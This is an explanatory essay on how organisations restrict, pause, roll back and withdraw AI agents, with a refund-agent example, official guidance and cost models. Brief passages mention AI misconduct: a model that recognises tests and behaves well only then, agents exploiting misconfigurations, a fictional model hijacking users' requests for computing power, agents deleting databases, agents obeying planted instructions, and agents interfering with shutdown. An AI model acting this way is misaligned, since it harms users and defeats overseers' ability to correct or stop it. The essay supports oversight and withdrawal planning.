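# Pausing, restricting and withdrawing AI systems inside organisations

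## What it means to pause, restrict or withdraw an AI system

Organisations sometimes restrict, pause, roll back or withdraw an AI system, often after an incident, meaning an event in which the system caused harm or came close to it. People use these terms rather loosely. A restriction keeps the system in use with fewer users, permissions, data sources or tasks. A pause stops it for a time, with the intention of deciding later whether to resume. A rollback returns to an earlier model version, configuration or way of working. Withdrawal ends use of the system in some or all of the organisation.

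A retailer that uses AI in its customer service is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The company that supplies the system, or the model inside it, is the vendor. The retailer might first buy an AI assistant, which drafts a reply to each complaint while a member of staff decides whether to send it and whether to refund the money. If the retailer later lets the system send replies and pay refunds by itself, it has an AI agent, a system that takes actions.

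The border between the two is blurry in practice. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), publishes guidance for companies in the retailer's position. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It separates the range of actions a system can take from its autonomy, which is how far the system decides for itself what to do. People tend to conflate these properties, but a deployer can reduce either one alone. The retailer could require staff approval for every refund above $100, which would reduce the agent's autonomy without changing its range of actions. Or it could remove the agent's ability to make payments and leave it as much autonomy as before in answering customers.

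"The vendor" may also be several companies. IMDA describes a chain of suppliers that includes model developers, platform providers, toolmakers and the firms that combine these parts into a product. If a retailer asks its software supplier to change the model, the supplier may have to ask another company.

### Where a deployer can cut a system back

A language model cannot make a payment itself. It can only produce text requesting one, and a program around the model, which holds the password or digital key to the payment system, carries out the request. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, that this program is conventional software, so revoking its key stops the payments whatever the model produces. Many of the places where the retailer can intervene are in this software.

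Restricting an agent can start with limiting who uses it, for example by closing it to the general public but leaving it open to staff or to customers with an account. According to IMDA, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding agents first to its own employees, for low-risk systems and with no connection to outside tool servers, and widened access later. A deployer that has built such stages can return to an earlier one after an incident.

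The retailer can also limit the number and size of refunds. A cap of 20 refunds an hour, none above $50, limits losses to at most $1,000 an hour until somebody notices a problem, though it doesn't make any single refund more likely to be correct. The retailer can restrict what the agent reads, too. If the agent reads only the order record, and no web pages or attachments from strangers, an attacker has fewer places to hide instructions meant to hijack it.

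The main distinction when restricting an agent's tools is between read and write access. An agent that can look up a payment but cannot make one is close to being an assistant again. To enforce such limits, IMDA prefers access controls that prevent the agent from calling a tool to written instructions telling it not to, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction.

Before an organisation can restrict an AI system by task, it has to sort the tasks. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, alone. For another 30%, it proposes a fix for an engineer to approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. With these groups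 in place, Dayos could restrict the agent by moving one type of request into a stricter group and leaving everything else running.

If a new model version behaves worse than the old one, the deployer can withdraw it and go back. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats this rollback as a recovery procedure that needs testing, and warns against reducing it to an instruction to restore the old prompt. The deployer may also have to restore the earlier configuration, the matching versions of connected tools, and the format of the agent's stored memory. If the newer agent has spent a month saving customer notes in a format the older one cannot read, the older one cannot simply resume work.

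The last question is whether the system runs at all. A kill switch is a means, prepared in advance, of stopping a system immediately. Perez thinks the image is misleading because it suggests that stopping is a single act and that a system is either on or off. Perez distinguishes soft stops, which remove permissions or tools, from hard stops, which revoke the system's identity and all its authorisations. Even after a hard stop in one place, activity can continue elsewhere. The retailer's agent may already have queued refunds that the payment system will still process, or handed part of the job to a second agent. This is one reason for IMDA's advice to give each agent its own identity and list all agents in a central register. If a retailer's agent shares a key with the warehouse software, revoking that key stops the warehouse as well.

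### Which measures need the vendor

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the best-known classification of such measures, is written for developers of the most capable models rather than for the organisations that use them. It covers catastrophes that could cause up to millions of deaths, and lists five kinds of correction that a developer can apply to a model already in use. A retailer with a refund problem can still use the classification, provided it asks who is able to take each measure.

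| Kind of correction | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | What the retailer can do alone | What needs the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Lists of barred or approved users | Close the agent to some customers or staff | Bar a user from the model everywhere |
| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Cap conversations and refunds per hour | Cap traffic to the model from all its customers |
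| Limits on capabilities or features | Output filters, session resets, less autonomy, retraining to remove an ability | Filter replies, reset sessions, require staff approval | Retrain the model or change its built-in filters |
| Limits on uses | Bans on high-stakes applications, narrower models, fewer tools | Take tasks and tools away from the agent | Train a narrower model, or forbid a use to all customers |
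| Shutdown | Removal from the market, powering off, destruction, a ban on relaunch until independent review | End its own use | Stop the model for everyone |

This list has no separate headings for two of the retailer's options, choosing which data the system reads and choosing which version of the model runs. A developer can see little of its customers' data. Choosing a version is more complicated, because the retailer can choose an older one only while the vendor still offers it.

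The column on what the retailer can do alone also depends on the retailer running the program around the model. If it has bought a finished agent by subscription, the vendor runs that program, and the retailer can change only the settings the product offers. It can still limit the agent's access to its own systems and data. MSD, a pharmaceutical company in IMDA's case studies, by default confines the agents built into its suppliers' software to those suppliers' own systems, so that they cannot act freely across MSD's data. IMDA also suggests asking vendors about narrowly scoped keys and logs of the agent's actions, and scaling back the planned use where a product lacks them. The section on contracts and procurement covers whether a contract obliges the vendor to help.

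*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the five kinds as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine. But an organisation can target a restriction only if it has already built the means to do so. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages, ending on July 1. Customers who relied on the models lost access without having chosen or prepared for it.

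All of this assumes that the retailer uses the model through the vendor's service, sending each request over the internet to the vendor's computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download a copy and run it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because its restrictions are largely unenforceable once copies are in circulation. A deployer can keep running a version it trusts for as long as it likes, because no vendor can switch it off. This also means that no vendor can step in if that version turns out to be dangerous, or notice the danger in the deployer's traffic. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that no intermediary can monitor an agent that runs locally, and suggests relying on reports from the people and systems that deal with it. Responsibility for stopping a downloaded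 model falls almost wholly on whoever runs it.

An organisation may not know everyone who is using an AI system. Shadow AI is staff use of AI tools that their employer has not approved, and an order to withdraw a system does not affect copies or accounts that management does not know about.

### Stopping a system and undoing what it did

Suppose the retailer's agent misreads the terms of a promotion and pays 400 refunds overnight. Staff switch it off at eight in the morning. That prevents further refunds, but the 400 customers still have the money.

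*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents whose instructions change while they work, divides an agent's state into the information it has accumulated and the changes it has made to the outside world. Different rules govern whether anyone can undo those changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, adds a middle case. In the retailer's example, staff can delete the false belief about the promotion from the agent's memory, cancel refunds that are still partly processed, and try to recover money that has gone. The survey describes rollback as the rarest capability in the field. In the vast majority of the systems it covers, an agent that had acted irreversibly on a bad record could not return to a known good state.

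*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a stricter account of "undo", with three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants to restore it must already be able to do so without another person's help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. The refunds meet the first condition, since the retailer's accounts show what it paid and to whom. They fail the second if the retailer needs the customer or a bank to send the money back, and they fail the third because customers have received the money. The retailer can only compensate, which here means using a remedy that leaves some difference from the earlier state. It can bill the customers again, or absorb the loss and apologise to anyone who noticed.

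Restoring the exact state from before an agent's action can erase work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a later writer make legitimate changes to it, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the later changes. A procedure that merged the two sets of changes kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. A retailer that restores last night's order database to remove an agent's errors will also lose this morning's orders.

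The available figures on how much of what agents do cannot be undone measure different things. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 of them, about 21%, in their most severe class. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use agents. It covered nearly a million individual actions by agents built on the company's Claude models and judged only 0.8% irreversible, but nearly half of that use was software engineering, where earlier versions are normally saved. Both figures are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, the ratings matched the draft labels in 75 of 148 cases, and most of the rest were more severe. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and often could not see whether an action had taken real effect. An average is also a poor guide to a particular deployer. Anthropic gives sending an email to a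 customer as an example of an irreversible action, IMDA puts payments in the same group, and the retailer's agent handles almost nothing but customer emails and payments.

If the retailer holds each refund for a day before releasing the money, it can undo the night's work by switching off the agent and cancelling the queue. This is reversible deployment, which means putting a system into use in a way that lets the organisation undo both its use and its effects. Other parties sometimes provide part of the means of reversal, as banks do when they void fraudulent transactions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes extending such arrangements to agents in general, but cautions that users who expect an easy reversal may watch their agents less closely. Some harms, such as physical injury and the disclosure of private information, cannot be undone whatever the design.

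### Why the fallback has to come first

A fallback is the staff, older software or other model that does an AI system's work once the system is off. Customers will still write to a retailer after it switches off its customer service agent, for example. Without a fallback, the retailer has to choose between an agent it distrusts and no customer service at all, and it will be tempted to leave the agent running.

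O'Brien and colleagues expect shutdown to hurt users more than targeted limits would, because it can break the applications customers have built on a model, which could lead to deaths in some industries. They therefore ask developers to define fallbacks with their customers in advance. They also observe that two famous shutdowns, of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, were easy because little depended on either system yet.

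Organisations also need to plan how to stop a system. Perez notes that abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that the halt was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. The retailer faces a mild version of this problem. Some customers will be in the middle of a conversation and others will be waiting for promised refunds, so someone has to take over their cases.

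Fallbacks can also become unusable over time. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand as agents take it over, and the savings from an agent may come from scrapping the alternative. Dayos retired its previous ticketing software in 45 days and cut its annual licence costs by $121,000. Its agent now takes in every internal IT request, and the old software is no longer available as a fallback. An exit plan is a written and tested plan for leaving a vendor without interrupting essential work, and it is meant to identify this kind of dependence before it causes problems. Organisations should closely examine any backup model from the same supplier, since the order of June 2026 made both of Anthropic's new models unavailable on the same day.

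## The case for withdrawal as a safety measure

Most organisations test an AI system before relying on it, but O'Brien and colleagues argue that some dangers will get past any test, and that others will appear only after release because people keep finding ways to make a model do more. Being able to stop the system quickly limits the harm from both. The argument also applies to a retailer with a refund agent, though less is at stake.

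O'Brien and colleagues treat withdrawal as a later layer of defence, for when earlier ones have failed. They accept the engineering rule that it is better to remove a hazard than to respond to an accident, and they don't offer withdrawal as a substitute for careful design.

### What tests before release can miss

Methods for testing models were immature when O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2023, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone could try out. Some failures appear only under conditions that a test lacks, such as interaction with other companies' software or an attacker with time to experiment. Some harms build up too slowly for a test to catch. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

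Even a well-run test leaves a lot of room for error. If the retailer runs its agent on 500 old complaints and finds no wrong refunds, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.6%. An agent that handles 10,000 complaints a week could still issue 60 wrong refunds a week after passing that test. The estimate also assumes that future complaints will resemble the old ones, which may no longer be true once the retailer launches a new promotion.

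In 2023 the case for withdrawal rested mostly on first principles, with a few embarrassing chatbots as examples. Official guidance now takes it for granted. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint advice from the US government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA), deals with agents that exceed their instructions while developers are still training or testing them. The agencies advise building security controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They call these systems "super intelligence agents", but their definition covers systems that act autonomously towards a goal using tools.

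Capabilities can also grow after release. Researchers find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to tools, and developers issue small updates that may not go through the full set of tests. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises the hourly prompt limit for a model that has long been in safe commercial use. The model is unchanged, but agents built on it, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, can now run continuously. Some users deploy them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, and lifts it again only after spending several months tracking down the culprits and adding controls.

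A deployer can cause the same kind of jump. The retailer's assistant was a drafting tool until someone connected it to the payment system, and no test of its drafts would have shown how it would handle payments.

### Reactor shutdowns and trading halts

Emergency shutdown is routine in other industries where continued operation could be catastrophic. In a nuclear power plant, abnormal sensor readings trigger an automatic shutdown, in which control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after prices fall sharply. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, which gives people time to find out what is happening.

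In both cases someone set the threshold in advance, so nobody has to argue about it during the emergency. This matters most when software fails quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. A committee would have struggled to meet in that time.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Reactor operators can measure temperature and pressure, but no gauge detects a polite, plausible and wrong answer to a customer. A market-wide halt stops every broker at once, whereas a retailer that switches off its agent does so while its competitors keep theirs. A reactor also stays dangerous after shutdown, because its fuel keeps giving off heat and operators must keep cooling it. The precedents therefore make a good case for automatic stops where a failure is fast and easy to measure, such as a surge in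 the total value of refunds paid in an hour, but they are much less helpful for slow failures that only a person would recognise.

### The value of keeping a choice open

A further argument comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it intact. Waiting keeps both options open, because the area cannot be restored once it is developed. If more information will arrive in the meantime, comparing today's expected benefits and costs is biased towards development, even for a decision-maker with no dislike of risk, because the comparison leaves out the chance to act on what one learns. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment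 Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974).

For the retailer, the irreversible step might be disbanding the customer service team that the agent replaced. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent works well and disbanding the team saves €100,000. There is a 20% chance that it doesn't and losing the team costs €200,000. The expected gain from disbanding the team now is €80,000 minus €40,000, or €40,000, so it looks like the right decision.

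Now suppose six months of use would reveal which case the retailer is in. Waiting reduces the saving in the good case to €80,000. In the bad case, the retailer keeps its team and avoids the loss. The expected gain from waiting is 80% of €80,000, or €64,000. The retailer should keep the team for now, even though it probably won't need it.

The option value argument works only if waiting teaches the retailer something and one of the choices is harder to reverse than the other. An organisation that pauses a system and investigates meets both conditions if it can easily switch the system back on. If it learns nothing during the pause, it loses the use of the system and gains nothing in return. Withdrawal can also be irreversible, for instance if the retailer deletes the agent's configuration or gives up a contract it could not get again. Option value therefore supports pausing more clearly than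 permanent withdrawal, and it supports keeping a fallback most clearly of all.

### Four stages, from preparation to recovery

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work of stopping a system into four stages, which are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. They based them on a 2012 guide to computer security incidents from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST has since replaced that guide, and ExecutiveGov reports that the new version has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three mostly correspond to preparation, so an organisation that plans by the four stages would not have to start again.

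**Preparation** means linking each foreseeable danger to a trigger, an action and a person. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, the danger is that a model helps people design biological weapons, and the trigger is evidence that someone has used it to design a new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to safety-critical users and moves everyone else to the previous generation. At the retailer, if the agent paid out more than €2,000 in an hour, software would revoke its access to the payment system and call the duty manager.

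The duty manager needs the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues want response plans to state who may order a restriction or shutdown, and who decides when senior people are unavailable. They suggest that several people could hold this authority, as in Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to pause production. Amazon adapted the idea so that its customer service staff can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. Giving more people this authority makes it less likely that a dangerous system keeps running because the right manager is unavailable, but it will also produce more unnecessary stops.

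Preparing to withdraw a system includes preparing a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues caution that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, relying on a fallback may be riskier than keeping AI out in the first place.

Organisations need monitoring to detect when a trigger condition has occurred. Sources include user complaints, news reports, automatic checks of the system's output and repeated tests of the version in use. If the threshold is too low, staff receive so many false alarms that they begin to ignore them, or the system repeatedly shuts down for no reason, but if it is too high, staff miss real problems. O'Brien and colleagues propose low thresholds for mild measures, such as filtering output, and high ones for shutdown. This seems right, since a mistaken shutdown can do far more harm than a mistaken filter.

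Deployers could use the definition of a "control incident" from NIST, NSA and CISA as a trigger. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits on the task or safeguards for human oversight. The agencies also ask organisations to define and score near-misses. Their definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, because they count these actions as instructed. The retailer would want to stop a hijacked agent just as quickly, so it needs a broader trigger.

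Execution has two parts, containment and remediation. Containment stops the harm from spreading. For the retailer, this might mean cancelling the agent's access to payments. Remediation fixes the cause, and usually takes longer because someone has to find the cause and then check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary incident in which, between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests to a new model start to receive unrelated answers. An automatic limit, set at 3% unsatisfactory responses, cuts off everyone except a few essential users, who still get strange answers. By five o'clock the security team has noticed that all of these answers concern biology and has confirmed with customers that they didn't ask about it. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model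 down completely. The team later discovers that the model had been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for a research task.

In the story, the partial restriction failed because nobody yet understood the fault, and a full shutdown was possible at five in the morning only because the team leader already had permission. The plan therefore has to include full shutdown as an option and give someone permission in advance to order it. Because the story is fiction, it isn't evidence that such a plan would work.

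**Recovery** begins with deciding whether to resume. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing first, ideally with outsiders involved, and an extremely high bar for resuming use of any model that has proved capable of catastrophe. In their scenario, the company also checks whether an earlier model behaves the same way before returning to it, since a rollback is safe only if the older version lacks the fault.

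They also point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials, several of which paused when a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed the recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one of its trials. The process was slow and, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, controversial. Its advantage is that the people who decide whether to restart are not the ones losing money from the pause. The retailer could easily do the same by requiring someone outside the customer service department to approve the restart.

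Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's opinion column, writes that many organisations have well-rehearsed plans for cyberattacks but few have updated them for AI incidents. This is one practitioner's impression, not a survey finding.

### What NIST recommends

Mainstream official guidance also calls for deployers to be able to switch off their AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the institute's framework for managing AI risk, recommends in provision Manage 2.4 that organisations have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", and that they make sure people know who is responsible for doing so. "Supersede" here means bypass. Other provisions recommend considering workable non-AI alternatives, planning for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers, and having procedures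 for retiring a system safely.

NIST publishes a companion playbook with suggestions for each provision. The entry for this one, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, warns that unintended performance does not always increase risk. A system that does something unexpected may be harmless, and one that works exactly as intended may still hurt people. The entry then gives five situations in which deactivation may be necessary:

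- The system has reached the end of its life.
- Its risks exceed what the organisation is willing to tolerate.
- The organisation lacks the capacity to fix the problem.
- The available fixes would not meet legal or other standards.
- Monitoring reveals an approaching danger that nobody can fix in time.

In three of these five situations, the reason to stop is that no good enough repair is available. A small firm with no AI engineers should therefore be readier to withdraw a system than a large firm with a team on call, even if the fault is identical. The playbook entry also recommends preserving evidence, investigating the root cause, and setting criteria for returning a repaired system to use.

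NIST leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds for unacceptable risk. NIST's *AI RMF Playbook* describes its suggestions as voluntary, and organisations may use as many or as few as they like.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is still the current version, though a revision is in progress. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which bears on deactivation.

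The joint guidance of October 2026 sets out ten practices, also voluntary. They include building ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, running drills, and verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and say only that it may also apply to deployers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. Three years after O'Brien and colleagues wrote, the US government has endorsed the ability to stop an AI system but has not settled how to divide these responsibilities.

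### An illustration in numbers

A simple model helps to show when stopping is worth the cost. It is only an illustration, and all the figures in it are invented. The harm an organisation suffers before a faulty system stops is:

harm = hourly harm × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to execute) + harm that nobody can undo

Suppose the retailer's agent causes €1,000 of harm an hour, and staff take 6 hours to notice, 2 hours to agree on a response and half an hour to carry it out. The agent causes €8,500 of harm in those 8.5 hours, plus any irreversible harm, such as the release of customers' private details.

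Most of this loss builds up before anyone detects the problem, so an organisation that buys a kill switch but neglects its monitoring is misspending its money. Halving the detection time would save €3,000, and giving a night manager the authority to decide in 15 minutes would save €1,750. A kill switch that cut the last half-hour to nothing would save only €500.

The model assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate, which is often too optimistic. If the hourly rate starts at €1,000 but doubles every two hours, because the agent's errors feed into other systems, the total after 8.5 hours is about €52,000. In that case, halving the detection time saves roughly €35,000.

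Once staff notice the fault, they must choose what to do during the 48-hour repair. They can keep running the agent as before, or withdraw it and use a fallback that costs €600 an hour in overtime and delays. They can also restrict it, for example by requiring approval for each refund, which costs €150 an hour in staff time and leaves a tenth of the harm.

| Choice | Cost per hour | Cost over 48 hours |
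|---|---|---|
| Carry on | €1,000 of harm | €48,000 |
| Withdraw and use the fallback | €600 for the fallback | €28,800 |
| Restrict | €150 for approvals and €100 of remaining harm | €12,000 |

Restriction is clearly the cheapest option here, but the ranking depends on the numbers. Withdrawal becomes cheaper if restriction leaves more than 45% of the harm instead of a tenth, if the fallback costs less than €250 an hour, or if the harm exceeds €4,500 an hour, because even a tenth of that is expensive. If the harm is below about €167 an hour, carrying on is cheapest.

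Withdrawal is worse than doing nothing if the fallback costs more than €1,000 an hour, which could easily happen in an organisation that has dismissed the people who used to do the work. A large one-off switching cost can also make withdrawal the worse option. If moving to the fallback costs €20,000 before it handles a single complaint, withdrawal comes to €48,800, slightly worse than carrying on for 48 hours. For a repair lasting a week, withdrawal would still be much better.

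The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to withdraw a system rather than restrict it. If the restricted agent has a 2% chance of leaking data, and a leak would cost €1 million, the expected cost of restriction rises by €20,000, from €12,000 to €32,000.

Soon after an incident, staff are unlikely to know how much harm a restriction would prevent. Suppose it is equally likely to prevent nine tenths of the harm or none of it. Restricting the agent for the full 48 hours in either case would then cost €33,600 on average, more than withdrawing it.

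But the staff could also pause the agent for six hours, find the cause, and then choose between restriction and the fallback. This costs €21,450 on average, less than committing to either at the start. Restricting the agent immediately and watching for six hours before choosing costs €22,050 on average. Because the two costs are so close, the case for pausing first rests mostly on preventing irreversible harm, such as a leak of personal data, which a restricted agent might still cause during those six hours.

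## The case against relying on withdrawal

In its calculations, the retailer assumes that it can switch the agent off at a known cost and that doing so will stop the harm. Critics of withdrawal doubt one assumption or the other. Many firms regard removal as an overreaction to faults they could repair. Some scholars of technology expect removal to become impractical by the time anyone has a reason to want it. Others worry that the shutdown will come too late, or that a capable agent will interfere with it.

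### Repairing the permissions instead

After an incident, firms commonly argue that the AI was not at fault. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls for an outage that involved one of its AI coding tools. The company also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with such tools, according to The Decoder.

The argument against relying on withdrawal is that it removes the agent but leaves in place the permissions that made the harm possible. An agent can do only what its access allows. If it deletes a database, somebody gave it the right to delete databases and nobody required a second person to approve. An employee with the same access could have made the same mistake, and so could the next tool. Correcting the permissions protects against both and lets the organisation keep using the agent for useful work.

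*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had set their coding agents to run commands without asking first, because the questions interrupted their work. Their computers also held passwords to live databases, and two of the agents deleted tables from those databases. No harm followed, because the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, but nothing in the set-up distinguished temporary tables from critical ones.

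The case raises a problem for the firms' remedy, though, because these developers already had a check and switched it off. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how people and agents fail together, observes that on long tasks users often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the finished result. Suppose a fifth of the retailer's 10,000 weekly complaints end in a refund and each approval takes a minute. Staff would spend more than 33 hours a week on approvals, and someone would soon suggest checking only the large refunds.

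It is also unclear how many incidents result from permissions. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined serious failures at Microsoft between 2020 and early 2024. Configuration problems caused 24.5% of them and operating errors another 12.7%, while only 14.5% showed up mainly as bad output from a model or its content filters. That supports the firms, but these were failures of a vendor's cloud service, and about half were cases of degraded performance. They provide little evidence about agents that act inside a customer's business.

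*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of incidents involving agents, finds that the most common root cause is untrusted instruction, where an agent obeys text an outsider has planted in something it reads. Authority without a check is a much less common cause. Narrower permissions would limit what a hijacked agent can do, but it would still obey the next planted text. Many of the hijackings probably also needed an overly generous permission to do damage, but the catalogue gives each incident a single root cause, so its counts can't show how many.

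This argument has a weakness. Most incidents need several conditions at once, such as a password that opens the live database and an agent that decides to delete something in it. Firms tend to pick the condition they can fix most easily and call it the cause. If the same password had sat on the same computers for five years without trouble, it would be just as reasonable to call the agent the cause, since the agent is what changed.

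Repair also takes time, and the organisation has to do something with the system in the meantime. In the Microsoft data, code bugs caused 21.5% of incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. They ended 15.2% by rollback, and often treated the symptoms before anyone knew the cause. Chen and colleagues explain that strange output from a model could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or misuse by a customer. A firm therefore usually has to investigate before it can say that the problem was only a permission.

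The system may also lack a suitable setting to correct. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files and traced the causes to the model, the software around it and the user. It concluded that existing mechanisms offer too little information about what agents do with files and too little control over their actions.

The objection is a good one against permanent removal, then, and a fairly poor one against a pause.

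### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made the classic statement of the second objection in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies to AI. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

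The retailer becomes less able to withdraw the agent at about the same rate as it learns whether it should. In the first month, it can return to its old way of working in an afternoon, but it has seen few errors and has no reason to. Two years later, it has a long record of errors, but it has also promised its customers instant replies, connected the agent to the warehouse and let most of the old team go.

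Dependence can grow even if the product is mediocre. Once enough people use a product, they know how it works, other products connect to it and its costs have fallen, so it can be more useful in practice than a better alternative. The economist Brian Arthur called this lock-in, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends the idea to AI.

O'Brien and colleagues, who want developers to be able to withdraw dangerous models, largely concede the point. They expect dependence to worsen as more people adopt models and use them for more sensitive purposes. They also expect customers and shareholders to resist corrections, and say regulators might too, which would be a problem for any plan that relies on regulators to insist on a stop.

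Beyond describing the dilemma of control, Collingridge wrote largely about how to escape it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma rarely engage with this work. Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover and correct quickly. He called the cost of remedying a wrong decision its "control cost". When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice was a mistake.

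Some invented figures show how the advice works. Suppose one agent would save the retailer €120,000 in its first year but cost €200,000 to remove at the end of that year, because it would be built into every other system. A simpler agent would save €100,000 and cost €30,000 to remove. The simpler agent is the better choice if the chance of removal is above about 12%. By choosing it, the retailer gives up €20,000 of first-year savings to make removal cheaper. Collingridge accepted that choosing flexible technologies often means giving up economies of scale.

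A second reply comes from the history of regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but far from absolute. One group of successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. Regulators could know what exhaust fumes do without understanding every new engine, and they caught up after letting millions of dirty cars onto the road. In civil aviation and nuclear power, possible failures were harder to predict, but a small number of expert organisations ran the equipment and built several layers of protection into it.

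How far this helps with AI depends on the harm. Wrongly paid refunds are a familiar problem that accountants had controls for long before language models existed, but a gradual decline in staff's ability to judge complaints is much less familiar. The article counts AI among the hard cases because the term covers so many capabilities and uses that both the risks and the right targets for control are hard to identify.

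These successes are also better evidence that societies can restrict a technology at a late stage than that they can give it up. Regulators made cars cleaner and added safeguards to reactors, but they generally didn't remove either. The phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, is an exception, and it depended on having substitutes.

### When whole institutions depend on AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry about dependence to the possibility that humanity permanently loses influence over its own institutions without a sudden AI takeover.

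"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well at present partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. In its view, it matters at least as much that these institutions need people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them fairly healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI does most of this work, that need disappears, and votes and purchases also lose much of their force. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to anyone else.

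A handover to AI can happen without anyone planning it. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, sometimes well before it can replace them, which makes the handover harder to avoid.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will correct each other, with the state restraining companies and public opinion restraining the state. Similar incentives act on all of them, and solving a problem in one place can move it elsewhere. For instance, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, citizens come to depend on it at the same time as it stops needing them.

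If this is right, withdrawal by individual organisations has two gaps. First, organisations usually stop a system after an incident, and here there may be no incident, since every system might be doing what its owner asked. Second, an organisation may have no fallback. Even a retailer with an excellent exit plan can't rehire complaint handlers if nobody has learned the job for ten years.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening human control over important institutions and measuring the loss of human influence, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping that loss.

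Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario leaves out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them, and that its feedback loops all make matters worse. People organise, governments come into conflict with companies, and some countries adopt a technology that others reject, so a trend may split or reverse. People's responses also depend on what they believe AI will do to them, and they may act on that belief long before the effects arrive.

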